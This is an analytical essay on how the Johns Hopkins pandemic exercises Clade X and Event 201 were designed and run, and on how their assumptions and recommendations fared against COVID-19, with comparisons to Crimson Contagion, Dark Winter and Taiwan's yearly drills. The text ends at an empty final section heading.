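# Clade X and Event 201 as models for AI crisis simulations

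## How Clade X and Event 201 were designed and run

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group at the university's school of public health, ran two pandemic exercises, Clade X in May 2018 and Event 201 in October 2019. In each, prominent people sat round a table and played decision-makers in an invented outbreak while an audience watched. COVID-19 appeared within weeks of Event 201, so the organisers' assumptions and advice could soon be compared with a real pandemic. Such a comparison is rarely possible, which makes the two exercises unusually useful to anyone designing or judging a simulation of an AI crisis, though how much they can learn from them depends on how the organisers built them.

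Clade X and Event 201 were tabletop exercises, facilitated discussions in which players say what they would do as an invented crisis unfolds. In a functional exercise, organisations carry out tasks they would perform in a crisis. A health department might ring every hospital in its area to count free beds and find that half its phone numbers are wrong, which a discussion would not reveal. In a wargame, unlike in either type of exercise, the choices of players, often on opposing sides, change what happens next. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) describes a wargame as a tool for exploring human decision-making, in which players often find that they must make unanticipated decisions before the game can continue. Clade X and Event 201 left little room for such decisions because the designers wrote the decisions beforehand.

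### Purpose and players

According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* page, the exercise was meant to illustrate the strategic decisions that could prevent a severe pandemic or reduce the damage, and to educate senior leaders, policy specialists and the general public. The Center contrasted this with exercises that test a single organisation's protocols. Its *Event 201* page gives much the same aim and adds a focus on areas where governments and private companies would have to work together. For both exercises, the organisers picked policy problems they already knew about and built a story to illustrate them.

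The organisers had run similar exercises before. In Dark Winter, in June 2001, a similar group of policy experts responded to a simulated terrorist release of smallpox in American shopping malls. An analysis of that exercise suggested that, unless vaccination stopped the outbreak within two months, it could infect 3 million people and kill 1 million. In Atlantic Storm, in 2005, political leaders responded to another simulated smallpox attack, at a time when governments had stockpiled vaccine. Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation*, which describes both exercises, explains that a smallpox outbreak in a world with vaccines is not the worst case, and that Clade X reflects this. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, funded both Clade X and Event 201. The World Economic Forum and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation co-hosted Event 201.

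Clade X had ten players, who sat as a committee of the National Security Council, the body that advises the US president on security. Several had held the office they played, or one close to it. Julie Gerberding, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), played the CDC director; Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, played the majority leader; and Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, played the attorney general. Tom Inglesby, the Center's director and one of the organisers, played the national security adviser, according to KFF's *Outbreak Simulation Highlights Strengths, Weaknesses Of U.S., Global Pandemic Response*. Nobody played the president. The committee could only make recommendations, and the organisers decided what the president did with them.

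Event 201 had fifteen players and a looser premise. They formed a team of decision-makers who had come together "to recommend actions", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019). George Gao, head of China's CDC, sat with Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and with executives from Marriott, Lufthansa, UPS, Johnson & Johnson and the public relations firm Edelman. The Center listed them under their real jobs. The advantage is that Lufthansa's head of crisis management knows what an airline does when a border closes, which a former senator probably doesn't. The drawback is that no such body exists with the power to order anything, so the players never had to settle who was in charge.

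### The outbreaks and the model

The designers of Clade X mixed aspects of real events with researched fiction, according to PreventionWeb's *Clade X exercise*. Eric Toner, the Center scholar who led the team for both exercises, spent a year on it. In the scenario, a new parainfluenza virus causes outbreaks of respiratory disease in Frankfurt and Caracas. Parainfluenza viruses normally give people colds, but this one has genes from Nipah virus, which is rare and extremely lethal. A group called A Brighter Dawn engineered and released it to shrink the human population. The designers based the group largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Each infectious person infects two or three others, and more than a tenth of infected people die. Toner told Business Insider that the virus was therefore about as contagious and deadly as SARS, the coronavirus that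 infected more than 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003. He also said that a natural pathogen would require much the same response. However, the engineered origin gave the security officials in the exercise a culprit to pursue.

Event 201 simulated a natural outbreak. A coronavirus modelled largely on SARS passes from bats to pigs to people on Brazilian pig farms, then spreads through hospitals and, much faster, through the crowded poor districts of South American megacities. Unlike SARS, it spreads easily from people with mild symptoms. Air travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. A fictional antiviral drug helps the sick but does little to limit the spread, and no vaccine can be available in the first year.

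The case numbers came from a model that Rivers (2019) set out in *Event 201 Model* a week before the exercise. The model divided the population into six compartments by stage of infection and used differential equations to calculate how fast people moved between them. Half of the infectious people had a mild illness and recovered. The other half became severely ill, and on average 14 per cent of them died, for an overall fatality rate of 7 per cent. After the first outbreak in South America, Rivers seeded 300 of the world's largest cities with one to four imported cases each, at an accelerating pace, and ran the model for each city. The basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible, was 1.7 overall and ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 between cities.

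Rivers called the reported counts conservative because they covered only severe cases in the modelled cities. However, the simulated outbreak followed an uninterrupted course, which would tend to make the counts too high. Rivers noted that people change their behaviour in a real outbreak, and that this tends to slow its growth.

In the early months of the Event 201 scenario, the cumulative number of cases doubles every week, so *C* cases today become *C* × 2ᵗ after *t* weeks. If a government could act at 100 cases but waits two weeks, it faces 100 × 2² = 400 cases. If it waits ten weeks, it faces 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400, and a contact-tracing service that could have coped with the first 100 would need to be about a thousand times larger. Cases can double weekly only early on, because the virus runs out of susceptible people. Thirty-three doublings from a single case would exceed the world's population,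 so growth must slow well before that.

### What the players saw and had to decide

Players learned of events through injects, the new information that organisers feed into an exercise. In Clade X these were twelve news bulletins and an epilogue from a fictional network, GNN, and briefings from National Security Council "staff". About twenty fact sheets on subjects such as quarantine law and ventilator stocks supported them. *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (2018), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, show the sequence of a bulletin, a briefing and then a question on the screen. The day had four segments, each a meeting set at a later date in the scenario. The case counts below come from the slides, except the count for the first meeting, which comes from Business Insider.

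| Meeting, by scenario date | Reported cases and deaths worldwide | Main questions to the players |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May, four weeks after the first illness | More than 400 cases, 50 deaths | Suspend air travel from Germany and Venezuela? Send a large medical team to Venezuela? |
| 1 June, six weeks | More than 5,056 cases, 632 deaths | How does a biological weapon change the response? Take federal control of a quarantine in Massachusetts? Bring US personnel home from affected countries? |
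| 17 June, eight weeks | 34,172 cases, 7,399 deaths | What to do about hospitals that refuse patients? Send troops to Jordan, where terrorists have taken a city? |
| 15 September, five months | About 8.7 million cases, 3.1 million deaths | Who gets the vaccine first? |

The travel question shows how the designers made a decision hard, because players could defend either answer from the briefing alone. Airport screening might miss people whose symptoms were mild or had not yet appeared. Australia, China and Singapore had already shut down travel from both countries, and 65 per cent of the American public wanted the United States to do the same. But the United States did $170 billion of trade a year with Germany and received 40,000 travellers a week from there, and a suspension would break World Health Organization and World Trade Organization agreements.

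By the fourth meeting, players had to decide who should be vaccinated first. A company expected to make 5 million vaccine doses a month at first. Players could favour people with key functions, such as health workers, soldiers and utility staff (29.5 million people), or those most likely to benefit, such as the old, the very young and the pregnant (85 million), or hold a lottery. At the initial rate, and with one dose each, vaccinating the first group would take about six months and the second about seventeen. The company hoped to expand production fast enough to make these waits much shorter.

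Event 201 followed the same pattern of bulletins, briefings and discussion, but it lasted three and a half hours instead of a day, and the organisers arranged it by topic. The players discussed medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests), trade and travel, finance, and communications, in that order. Event 201 covered more about the economy and misinformation than Clade X did, but in less depth. Even if the four discussions had filled the entire session, the fifteen players would have averaged three and a half minutes each per topic.

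Nearly 150 invited guests watched Clade X in a Washington hotel, and nearly 130 watched Event 201 in New York. Anyone could watch both by livestream. This was a sensible choice for exercises meant to educate the public, but it probably made participants less candid, since a serving official on camera has reasons not to admit that a department wouldn't know what to do.

Each exercise ended with a hotwash, an immediate discussion of how it had gone. The Center asked the Clade X players what they would take away, what had surprised them most, and what governments should do differently. Its own six policy recommendations come before these questions in the slides, so it had drafted them before asking the players for theirs. The recommendations are therefore better read as the organisers' prior view than as findings from the exercise.

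### The death tolls

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) reports that the simulated Clade X pandemic killed 150 million people within a year, including 15 million in the United States. Business Insider gave the same global toll but over 20 months. Event 201's scenario ended at 18 months, with 65 million dead and the pandemic only beginning to slow.

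The mock virus killed 150 million people in Clade X, but Fox News put the toll at 900 million in a headline, and other outlets repeated the number. The larger figure comes from Toner, who told Business Insider that a disease like this could kill 900 million, more than a tenth of humanity, if efforts to make a vaccine continued to fail. The slides for the last meeting also chart mortality against the timing of a vaccine. With a fatality rate a little above 10 per cent, the virus would have to infect most people on Earth to kill 900 million.

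Neither exercise produced a forecast. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* reported the 65 million deaths as an estimate from a panel of health, security and economic experts, and called it probably far too high. The figure followed from the rates Rivers had chosen, and the players made no estimates. At 7 per cent fatality, it implies roughly 930 million infections. The Center later attached a notice to the model saying that it could not be applied to the new coronavirus.

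### How far the players could change the story

The players could change the scenario very little. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described their discussions as unscripted, but the events around them followed a script. The second Clade X meeting opened with the news that the President had suspended travel from Germany and Venezuela for four weeks and had decided against medical aid to Venezuela. The fourth opened with American troops already in Jordan. The Center's published slides contain one version of each update, with no alternative in case the committee advised something different. Because the President was absent from the meetings, any conflict between the committee's advice and the next slide could be explained as the President overruling the committee. The timing also limited the players' influence. At the last meeting, the worldwide count was 3.1 million deaths, about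 2 per cent of the final toll, so nearly all the deaths came after the players had made their last decisions.

There are decent reasons to use a script. It guarantees that every planned topic comes up, and it keeps a live broadcast on time. The organisers also don't have to decide, in front of experts, how many lives a travel ban would have saved. And a scripted exercise is easier to repeat with other groups. Inglesby later led a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, through the same basic scenario (CSIS, *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise*), and congressional staff got an abridged version (NTI, *Risky Business*).

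An exercise with a scripted course cannot compare policies. The 150 million deaths would have occurred whether or not the committee closed the airports, so the toll is not evidence about airport closures. The same caution applies to the exercises' broader lesson. In *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*, Pearce (2019) observed that the Center's fictional pandemics all teach that "we are nowhere near prepared", and quoted Toner as saying that options are very limited once a severe pandemic is under way. The scripts made this true in the exercises. It may well be true of real pandemics too, but the evidence has to come from epidemiology and real outbreaks.

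The organisers fixed the plot in advance, but the players' conversation could still surprise them and so provide new evidence. When hospitals refused Clade X patients, the players had to work out what a federal government with little authority over private hospitals could do. After watching them, Toner concluded that even experienced and dedicated officials have trouble with such a crisis because the systems they would need do not exist. The fixed plot doesn't undermine that conclusion, but the conclusion is based on only ten people on one day, answering questions that Toner's own team had chosen.

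## What the organisers recommended, checked against COVID-19

At the end of Clade X, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security set six policy goals for the United States. After Event 201, the Center and its co-hosts made seven recommendations to governments, international organisations and businesses in *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response*. Much of this advice, such as building a strong public health system, was too general for anyone to dispute or for a pandemic to refute. COVID-19 is a better test of the two scenarios' assumptions and of the few recommendations that sensible people might have rejected.

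### The scenarios

| What the designers assumed | What happened in COVID-19 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many infected people have mild symptoms but can infect others | People with few or no symptoms spread the virus before anyone noticed | Borne out |
| Travel bans leak | The US barred most foreign travellers from China in February 2020, and the virus spread there anyway | Borne out, with exceptions |
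| Hospitals fill up and supplies run short | Hospitals in many countries ran out of beds and protective equipment | Borne out |
| Federal and state leaders give conflicting messages | Governors and the White House disagreed in public about closures and supplies | Borne out |
| Countries scramble for vaccines | Rich countries bought most of the early doses | Borne out |
| No vaccine arrives in the first year | Britain authorised one after eleven months | Missed, narrowly |
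| A diagnostic test exists within weeks | Most US public health laboratories could not use the official test for much of February 2020 | Missed |
| Leaders listen to their health agencies | The White House sidelined the CDC | Missed |
| Masks are a supply problem | Mask rules became a long political fight | Missed |
| The pandemic slows by month 18 as people become immune | New variants reinfected people, and the World Health Organization (WHO) ended the emergency only in May 2023 | Missed |

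The successes mostly concern the first months. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, published in August 2020, credited past exercises with much the same successes. Almost three years into the pandemic, Stern's *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed* found that the designers had done much worse on its later course. They had probably learned from outbreaks such as SARS, which ended before variants or public fatigue could matter much. The Clade X slides mention masks only in a line about surging demand. The Event 201 designers expected their pandemic to continue until there was a vaccine or 80 to 90 per cent of the world had been exposed, which makes sense only if infection gives lasting immunity. In 2025, *An Ominous Combination*, by the American advocacy group ACSH, was still warning of a summer wave from a new variant.

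The choice of virus may also have made the backlash against precautions harder to foresee. The original COVID-19 virus spread faster than the one in Event 201, but by most estimates it killed fewer than 1 per cent of those it infected, mainly the old, while the Event 201 virus killed 7 per cent. Few people will argue that precautions against a virus that deadly are excessive. Many people said this of the COVID-19 precautions, and neither exercise gave its players much practice at answering that objection.

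### Vaccines and scarce supplies

The first Clade X goal was to be able to produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens "within months not years". Event 201's hosts likewise asked governments to pay for faster development and manufacturing of medical countermeasures. They also wanted larger international stockpiles, so that poorer countries would not have to rely on the goodwill of richer ones. COVID-19 supports this advice more strongly than the organisers' other recommendations. Researchers estimate that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

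The designers nevertheless underestimated how fast a vaccine could come. In Event 201 there was no vaccine in the first year, and in Clade X, according to Scientific American, more than 20 months passed without one. The assumption looked reasonable in 2019, when no vaccine for any coronavirus was licensed (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Event 201 fact sheet, 2019). China reported the first cluster of COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the United States followed on 11 December. Russia had registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before completing large trials. Event 201's one-year assumption was therefore wrong by about a month, although hardly anyone had received a dose by the end of 2020.

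CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) argues that even this record speed was too slow. CEPI has an interest in that conclusion because it funds vaccine development, but the virus had already killed about 1.5 million people when Britain authorised a vaccine. Jane Halton, who chairs CEPI's board, was a player in Event 201.

Event 201's hosts had also warned that countries might be reluctant to share scarce medical resources, and during COVID-19 countries were reluctant. Governments and health organisations had to set up COVAX, a scheme for pooling vaccines, during the pandemic. In its lessons from an exercise it ran in 2022, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that public health leaders still lacked confidence in the arrangements for allocating supplies fairly.

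WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. According to *Preparing For the Next Pandemic* (Li, Blofield and colleagues, 2025), the agreement provides for a system to share pathogens and the benefits derived from them, and for a global supply network. These provisions are close to what Event 201's hosts wanted, and to the Clade X goal of a strong global health security system. It is uncertain whether countries will give up doses in an emergency. When asked whether the world was better prepared than before COVID-19, the head of the WHO answered "Yes and no" (Fortune, 2025).

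### Public health and the test that failed

Two more Clade X goals were a robust national public health system and a national plan for using all of the country's healthcare assets. Event 201's hosts recommended that governments and companies agree in advance on how to use the companies' logistics and distribution systems. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that biosecurity specialists had often neglected the "middle game" of an outbreak, when containment has failed and no vaccine exists. Health workers must then test people, trace their contacts and quarantine them on a huge scale, and the United States failed at the testing during COVID-19.

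In late January 2020, scientists in Washington state, New York and California were already checking tests of their own. However, laboratories needed emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which expected the CDC's test to meet the country's early needs. Two reports by the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), supply most of this chronology:

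- **15 January:** The scientist leading the CDC laboratory responsible for the test, which had a staff of two or three, asks for about 20 more people. About 13 come, some of them part-time.
- **4 February:** The FDA authorises the CDC's test, a day after receiving the complete application. The CDC starts shipping kits two days later.
- **10 February:** The CDC tells the FDA that ten public health laboratories are having trouble with one component. By 12 February the number is 26.
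- **21 February:** The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using the test. The CDC assures the FDA that this, with its own capacity in Atlanta, meets the nation's needs.
- **24 February:** The laboratories' association urges the FDA to let some of its members use tests they have developed themselves.
- **26 February:** The FDA allows laboratories to leave out the troublesome component.
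- **29 February:** The FDA lets qualified laboratories start testing before they apply for authorisation, and authorises New York State's test.

For 25 days, the United States had one authorised test, and most of the laboratories meant to use it could not. The CDC had shipped the kits before finishing its quality checks. One of its laboratories, short of space and under pressure to hurry, had made both the test's ingredients and synthetic viral material, two jobs normally kept apart. The CDC's investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, found that synthetic material had contaminated one component. In another component, two ingredients could bind to each other and produce a false positive. This was a design flaw, although an FDA official who visited in February had judged the design sound.

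In Clade X, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security covered the diagnostic test in one line of a staff briefing, "CDC developed a PCR test", and the discussion moved on. None of the center's fact sheets for the exercise has diagnostic testing in its title. Event 201's hosts included diagnostics in the products they said governments should fund, but funding was only part of the problem in February 2020. Kelly Wroblewski, who handled infectious diseases for the laboratories' association, told Scientific American that simulations had often overlooked laboratory testing.

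A tabletop exercise could not have found the contamination in an Atlanta laboratory. But the designers could have used a single slide to make the test fail, and asked the players who could authorise another test and how they would know where the virus was. An interagency task force on testing had existed since February 2019, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, and COVID-19 was its first emergency. Answering such questions in an exercise might have given a body like this some practice.

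### Leaders who did not want the advice

The Clade X organisers also wanted the national security community to be ready for infectious disease emergencies. The players agreed that one senior official whom the president listens to should coordinate the federal agencies. HeraldNet noted that the White House official responsible for pandemic response had left a week before the exercise. Beth Cameron, who had led a White House group on pandemic preparedness under President Obama, later told Scientific American that such an office could have helped coordinate testing.

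An office is of limited use to a president who doesn't want its advice. In March 2020 the CDC stopped giving press briefings while the administration reassured the public, and in July four former CDC directors wrote that the administration had silenced the agency and revised its guidelines. Scientific American found no earlier simulation that had explored a White House sidelining its own health agency. Clade X was poorly suited to exploring this, because nobody played the president and most of the players were former officials used to working with experts. Stern reports that the Center addressed this gap in 2022 with an exercise that took account of governments' attitudes to public health advice.

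The remaining Clade X goal is an international strategy for research that could increase pandemic risks. This goal cannot be checked against COVID-19 while the origin of the virus remains disputed.

### The country ranked first

On 24 October 2019, six days after Event 201, the Center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. Their researchers used public data to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries (Council on Foreign Relations, *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*). The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, and Yamey and Wenham (2020), who criticised the ranking, noted that Britain came second. On 27 February 2020 President Trump held up a copy of the index at a briefing and said, "We're rated number one." The FDA had approved a workaround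 for the faulty test kit only the day before.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with death rates up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31. Countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths, though a linear fit to the scores would account for only about a tenth of the variation in death rates. But the result depends heavily on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 among major European Union countries and Britain early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021, when higher scores went with fewer deaths.

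Official figures are also hard to compare. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more fully, which makes them look worse. Excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in a normal year, partly avoid this problem. On that measure the United States did badly but was far from the worst. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* lists Russia, Mexico and India among the countries with higher rates.

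The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* (2020) replied that the Index's main finding had been that no country was fully prepared. According to the GHS Index, three of its authors later argued in a medical journal that the American response was poor "despite robust capabilities". *Casualties of preparedness* makes the deeper criticism that the Index treated health security as a matter of technical infrastructure, and that better indicators would not have fixed this. The testing failure fits both accounts. The United States had excellent laboratories and a legal route to rapid authorisation, but only seven public health laboratories were using the test. The Index was a reasonable inventory of what countries possessed, but people can easily read a ranking as a forecast of how countries will perform.

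### Travel, trade and the economy

Event 201's hosts advised governments and transport companies to maintain travel and trade even in a severe pandemic. They worried that "unjustified border measures" would damage economies without stopping the disease. This was close to the standard view in public health, and the incomplete travel bans of early 2020 seemed to confirm it. The American ban on travellers from China exempted citizens and residents, and later restrictions on Europe came when the virus was already spreading in American cities.

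New Zealand's experience seems to count against the organisers' advice to keep travel open. It closed its border to nearly all foreigners in March 2020, quarantined returning citizens and eliminated local spread for long periods, and it had fewer deaths than it would expect in a normal year. Taiwan also restricted entry early and had seven COVID-19 deaths by August 2020. But both are islands, and both combined border controls with other measures, so their records don't show how much closing the border helped on its own. South Korea contained its first wave through testing and contact tracing without a general ban on foreign arrivals. A border closure seems to help most when it comes before the virus has spread widely, covers nearly everyone and gives the country time to put other measures in place. Few countries could meet the first two conditions.

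The dispute over entry bans continued in May 2026, when the CDC (2026) announced an order suspending entry for certain people from countries with Ebola. Specialists told ABC News (2026) that such bans may keep out some early cases but guarantee nothing. One of them, John Brownstein, supported targeted, temporary restrictions only as part of a wider effort to stop the disease at its source. He said that controlling Ebola depends on whether health workers can find and isolate people who have been exposed. This is harder when a virus spreads without symptoms, which strengthens the argument for closing borders early but also the argument that infected travellers will still get through.

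The organisers' advice on trade holds up well, but what they said about travel was too sweeping. They were wrong to treat the two as one thing. New Zealand kept freight moving while it kept people out.

Event 201's hosts also urged international organisations to find more money to support economies during a pandemic, and governments did have to spend enormous sums supporting businesses and households during COVID-19. But the hosts attributed much of the likely economic harm to "counterproductive behavior" by people, companies and countries, an explanation that barely accounted for governments deliberately closing businesses to save lives. The hosts also asked business leaders to lobby for preparedness before the next pandemic, but COVID-19 came too soon to test that recommendation.

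### Suppressing false messages

The last Event 201 recommendation was about misinformation. Parts of it were uncontroversial, such as releasing accurate information quickly and enlisting employers and faith leaders to pass it on. But the hosts also wanted media companies to make sure that "false messages are suppressed", with the help of technology.

The argument for this is that a false claim about a treatment or vaccine can kill people before anyone has time to refute it, and that social media companies already decide which posts most people see. The Center has kept the general aim, and after its 2022 exercise it advised countries to prepare to use their own laws and procedures to combat misleading health messages.

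Critics object that officials were sometimes wrong. In early 2020 American health officials told the public not to wear masks, then reversed that advice in April. The WHO declared in March 2020 that the virus was not airborne, a position it later abandoned. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and stopped in May because the question was still open. A company that removed everything that contradicted the authorities in March 2020 would have removed good advice about masks.

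Critics also objected to the government's part in these decisions. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to officials' pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not settle whether the pressure was lawful. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, and President Trump ordered federal officials not to take part in censoring Americans' speech.

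The advice also assumes that everyone knows which message is authoritative. In May 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the CDC would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children. Within days, ACSH reported, the CDC published a schedule that left the decision to parents and doctors. A company trying to follow Event 201's advice that week would have had to choose between the secretary and his own agency. Given the record of 2020, a general commitment to suppress whatever officials call false is not defensible, though correcting specific, dangerous falsehoods still is.

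### Why resemblance proves little

Event 201 became famous because it simulated a coronavirus pandemic weeks before a real one. So many people asked whether its designers had predicted the outbreak that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security issued its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), which denied that they had.

The resemblance is less remarkable than it looks, because organisations ran dozens of pandemic exercises in the two decades before COVID-19. Suppose there were 30, and each had a one in ten chance of bearing a striking resemblance to the next pandemic. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but a striking match is likely with any plausible figures. People then remember the exercise that matched and forget the others, many of which featured influenza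 or smallpox. The designers of Event 201 deserve no credit for the date, but they deserve some for choosing a coronavirus, since SARS and MERS had shown the danger and, as Stern notes, most exercises concentrated too much on influenza.

An exercise can also resemble a real event in details that matter little. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, in which tourists brought a new influenza virus from China to Chicago and 110 million Americans became infected. COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus instead, but the report on the exercise found that the department lacked both clear authority to lead a federal response and access to the money for one. Those findings were closer to the American failures of 2020 than Event 201's scenario of a coronavirus spreading from Brazilian pigs.

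The exercises may have contributed little even to the findings that proved correct. Think Global Health observed in 2020 that preparedness specialists had repeatedly identified the problems of the American response for two decades, including poor political leadership, confused communication and a lack of spare hospital capacity. An organiser who writes those problems into a scenario and then sees them happen has judged the existing literature well. A specific warning that few others were giving, such as that the CDC's first test might not work, would have been much better evidence of what an exercise can add.

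## What an exercise changes, and why many change little

A correct finding is useless until somebody acts on it. People with power have to pay attention to the exercise and see from it what is wrong. Somebody then has to take responsibility for fixing the problem and find the money, and staff have to practise the new arrangement until it works. Pandemic exercises have often got powerful people's attention and shown them the problems, but the later steps have seldom followed.

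### Dark Winter and the attacks that followed it

Dark Winter is the usual example of an exercise that worked. Soon afterward, the US government committed to a national supply of smallpox vaccine. In 2006, a year after Atlantic Storm, Congress passed the Pandemic and All Hazards Preparedness Act, which included money for research on emerging infections. Inglesby told Scientific American that the two exercises, along with fresh memories of the 2001 terrorist and anthrax attacks, had encouraged Congress to act.

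This is weak evidence of causation. Inglesby's Center helped to lead both exercises, and the attacks came only months after Dark Winter. The anthrax letters would have worried Congress about biological weapons without any exercise. By 2006 bird flu was also a concern. In November 2005 the head of the WHO, Lee Jong-wook, said of an influenza pandemic that "we do know that it will happen" (quoted in Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues, 2021, *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness*). Perhaps officials got a specific idea of what to buy from Dark Winter, but were willing to buy it because of the attacks.

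Clade X and Event 201 are a rough comparison because the same Center ran them in much the same way and no attack followed. Clade X had about twenty months to influence policy before COVID-19, and Scientific American concluded that exercises like it had not led policymakers to fund a better public health system. Event 201 had only weeks, so its lack of effect is weak evidence. J. Stephen Morrison of CSIS now doubts that simulations alone can persuade governments, and wonders whether people have to live through an epidemic first. The comparison is consistent with his view, but a handful of exercises can't establish it.

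### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion should have had a better chance of leading to change, because it included many of the organisations that would have to respond to a real pandemic. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it from January to August 2019. After two tabletop exercises and a seminar, HHS held a four-day functional exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals, more than 100 private-sector partners and more than 35 emergency operations centres. The functional exercise began at a point in the scenario 47 days after the first American case, when forecasters expected 586,000 Americans to die.

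HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) contains details that a discussion would probably have missed. Colorado asked how it could use its federal preparedness money in the emergency and never got an answer. On the first day, officials in New England asked for help deciding how hospitals should ration care, and were still waiting when the exercise ended. HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, sent the White House separate briefings, so people were unsure which were official.

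The most important findings concerned authority and money. Federal plans put HHS in charge of the response, but HHS could not assign tasks to other departments and had no money to pay them for help. FEMA can do both after a hurricane, using a disaster fund that opens when the president makes a declaration. Participants were unsure whether the law allowed such a declaration for a pandemic. Without one, HHS would have to ask Congress for money, which could take more than two months. HHS estimated that it would need over $10 billion immediately. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022), HHS's emergency fund held $56,508 on 1 January 2020. A separate reserve for the CDC held $105 million, about 1 per cent of HHS's estimate.

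HHS completed the report in January 2020, and several officials told the committee that the findings came too late to use against COVID-19. Rick Bright, who led the federal agency that develops medical countermeasures, replied that drafts had already circulated and that many people "chose to ignore" them. Both accounts are plausible. Nobody could have built mask factories in a few months, but the confusion about who was in charge was an old problem. In December 2017 federal departments had agreed to review two presidential directives that conflicted on this point, but the White House had revised neither by the time the committee reported five years later.

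The recommendations also left it unclear who had to do what. HHS wrote that the National Security Council "should consider assembling a working group" on one of the directives, and that Congress and the White House budget office should consider creating a $10 billion fund. HHS could not give orders to any of these bodies and set no deadline for either step. It had also been hard to get their attention for the exercise. *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a New York Times story that Pulse Uganda republished, found that the planning had happened "many layers down in the bureaucracy".

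HHS had a long record of not acting on such advice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 115 recommendations it had made to HHS since 2007 about leading emergency responses. By January 2022 HHS had implemented 33, although 49 of the 115 were made during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Portland Press Herald reports that in 2007 the GAO had urged HHS and the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, to hold rigorous joint exercises.

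### Vaccines and the "middle game"

According to Scientific American, discussion after both Clade X and Crimson Contagion turned to vaccines and away from the harder job of strengthening public health departments. This shift is the basis of Konyndyk's complaint about the neglected "middle game".

Federal spending supports Konyndyk's view. The Senate committee reports that three grant programmes, which help health departments, laboratories and hospitals prepare for emergencies, awarded about $1.4 billion in 2003 and about $1 billion in 2017. Pandemic exercises became popular during the same years. Congress can fund a vaccine contract once, after a scare, but contact tracers and laboratory staff need salaries even in years without an emergency.

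The criticism applies less well to what the organisers wrote. A strong public health system was one of the Clade X goals, and HHS asked Congress for yearly emergency money to match the expected needs of states and localities. The interest in vaccines was not a mistake either, given how many lives they saved. The organisers had recommended both, but it was easier to win support for vaccines.

### Taiwan's yearly drills

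Taiwan provides the best evidence for repeated practice. SARS killed more than 70 people there in 2003. The government then mapped out its emergency network. Morrison told Scientific American that it also held annual outbreak exercises for the next 17 years. When COVID-19 appeared in China, Taiwan's systems started quickly.

*Evaluating Simulations as Preparation for Health Crises like CoVID-19* (Reddin, Bang and Miles, 2021) describes an earlier review of exercises held in Taiwan and several South-East Asian countries before the 2009 influenza pandemic. Most of these places had only held discussions, but Taiwan had carried out a full-scale exercise at its national airport, in which staff dealt with a suspected case of bird flu on an arriving plane. Taiwan was also the only one with clear procedures for keeping services going and finding resources during a pandemic.

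But Taiwan also had officials who remembered SARS, a central command structure, and a national health insurer whose records could be matched with travel histories. A government that pays for drills every year probably takes outbreaks seriously in other ways too. Indonesia held a full-scale exercise in Bali in 2008, the first of its kind in the world, and later had one of the highest COVID-19 death tolls in Asia. The Bali exercise was twelve years old by then, so Taiwan may have done better because it repeated its drills, or only because it was richer and better organised.

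### How practical, how hard and about what

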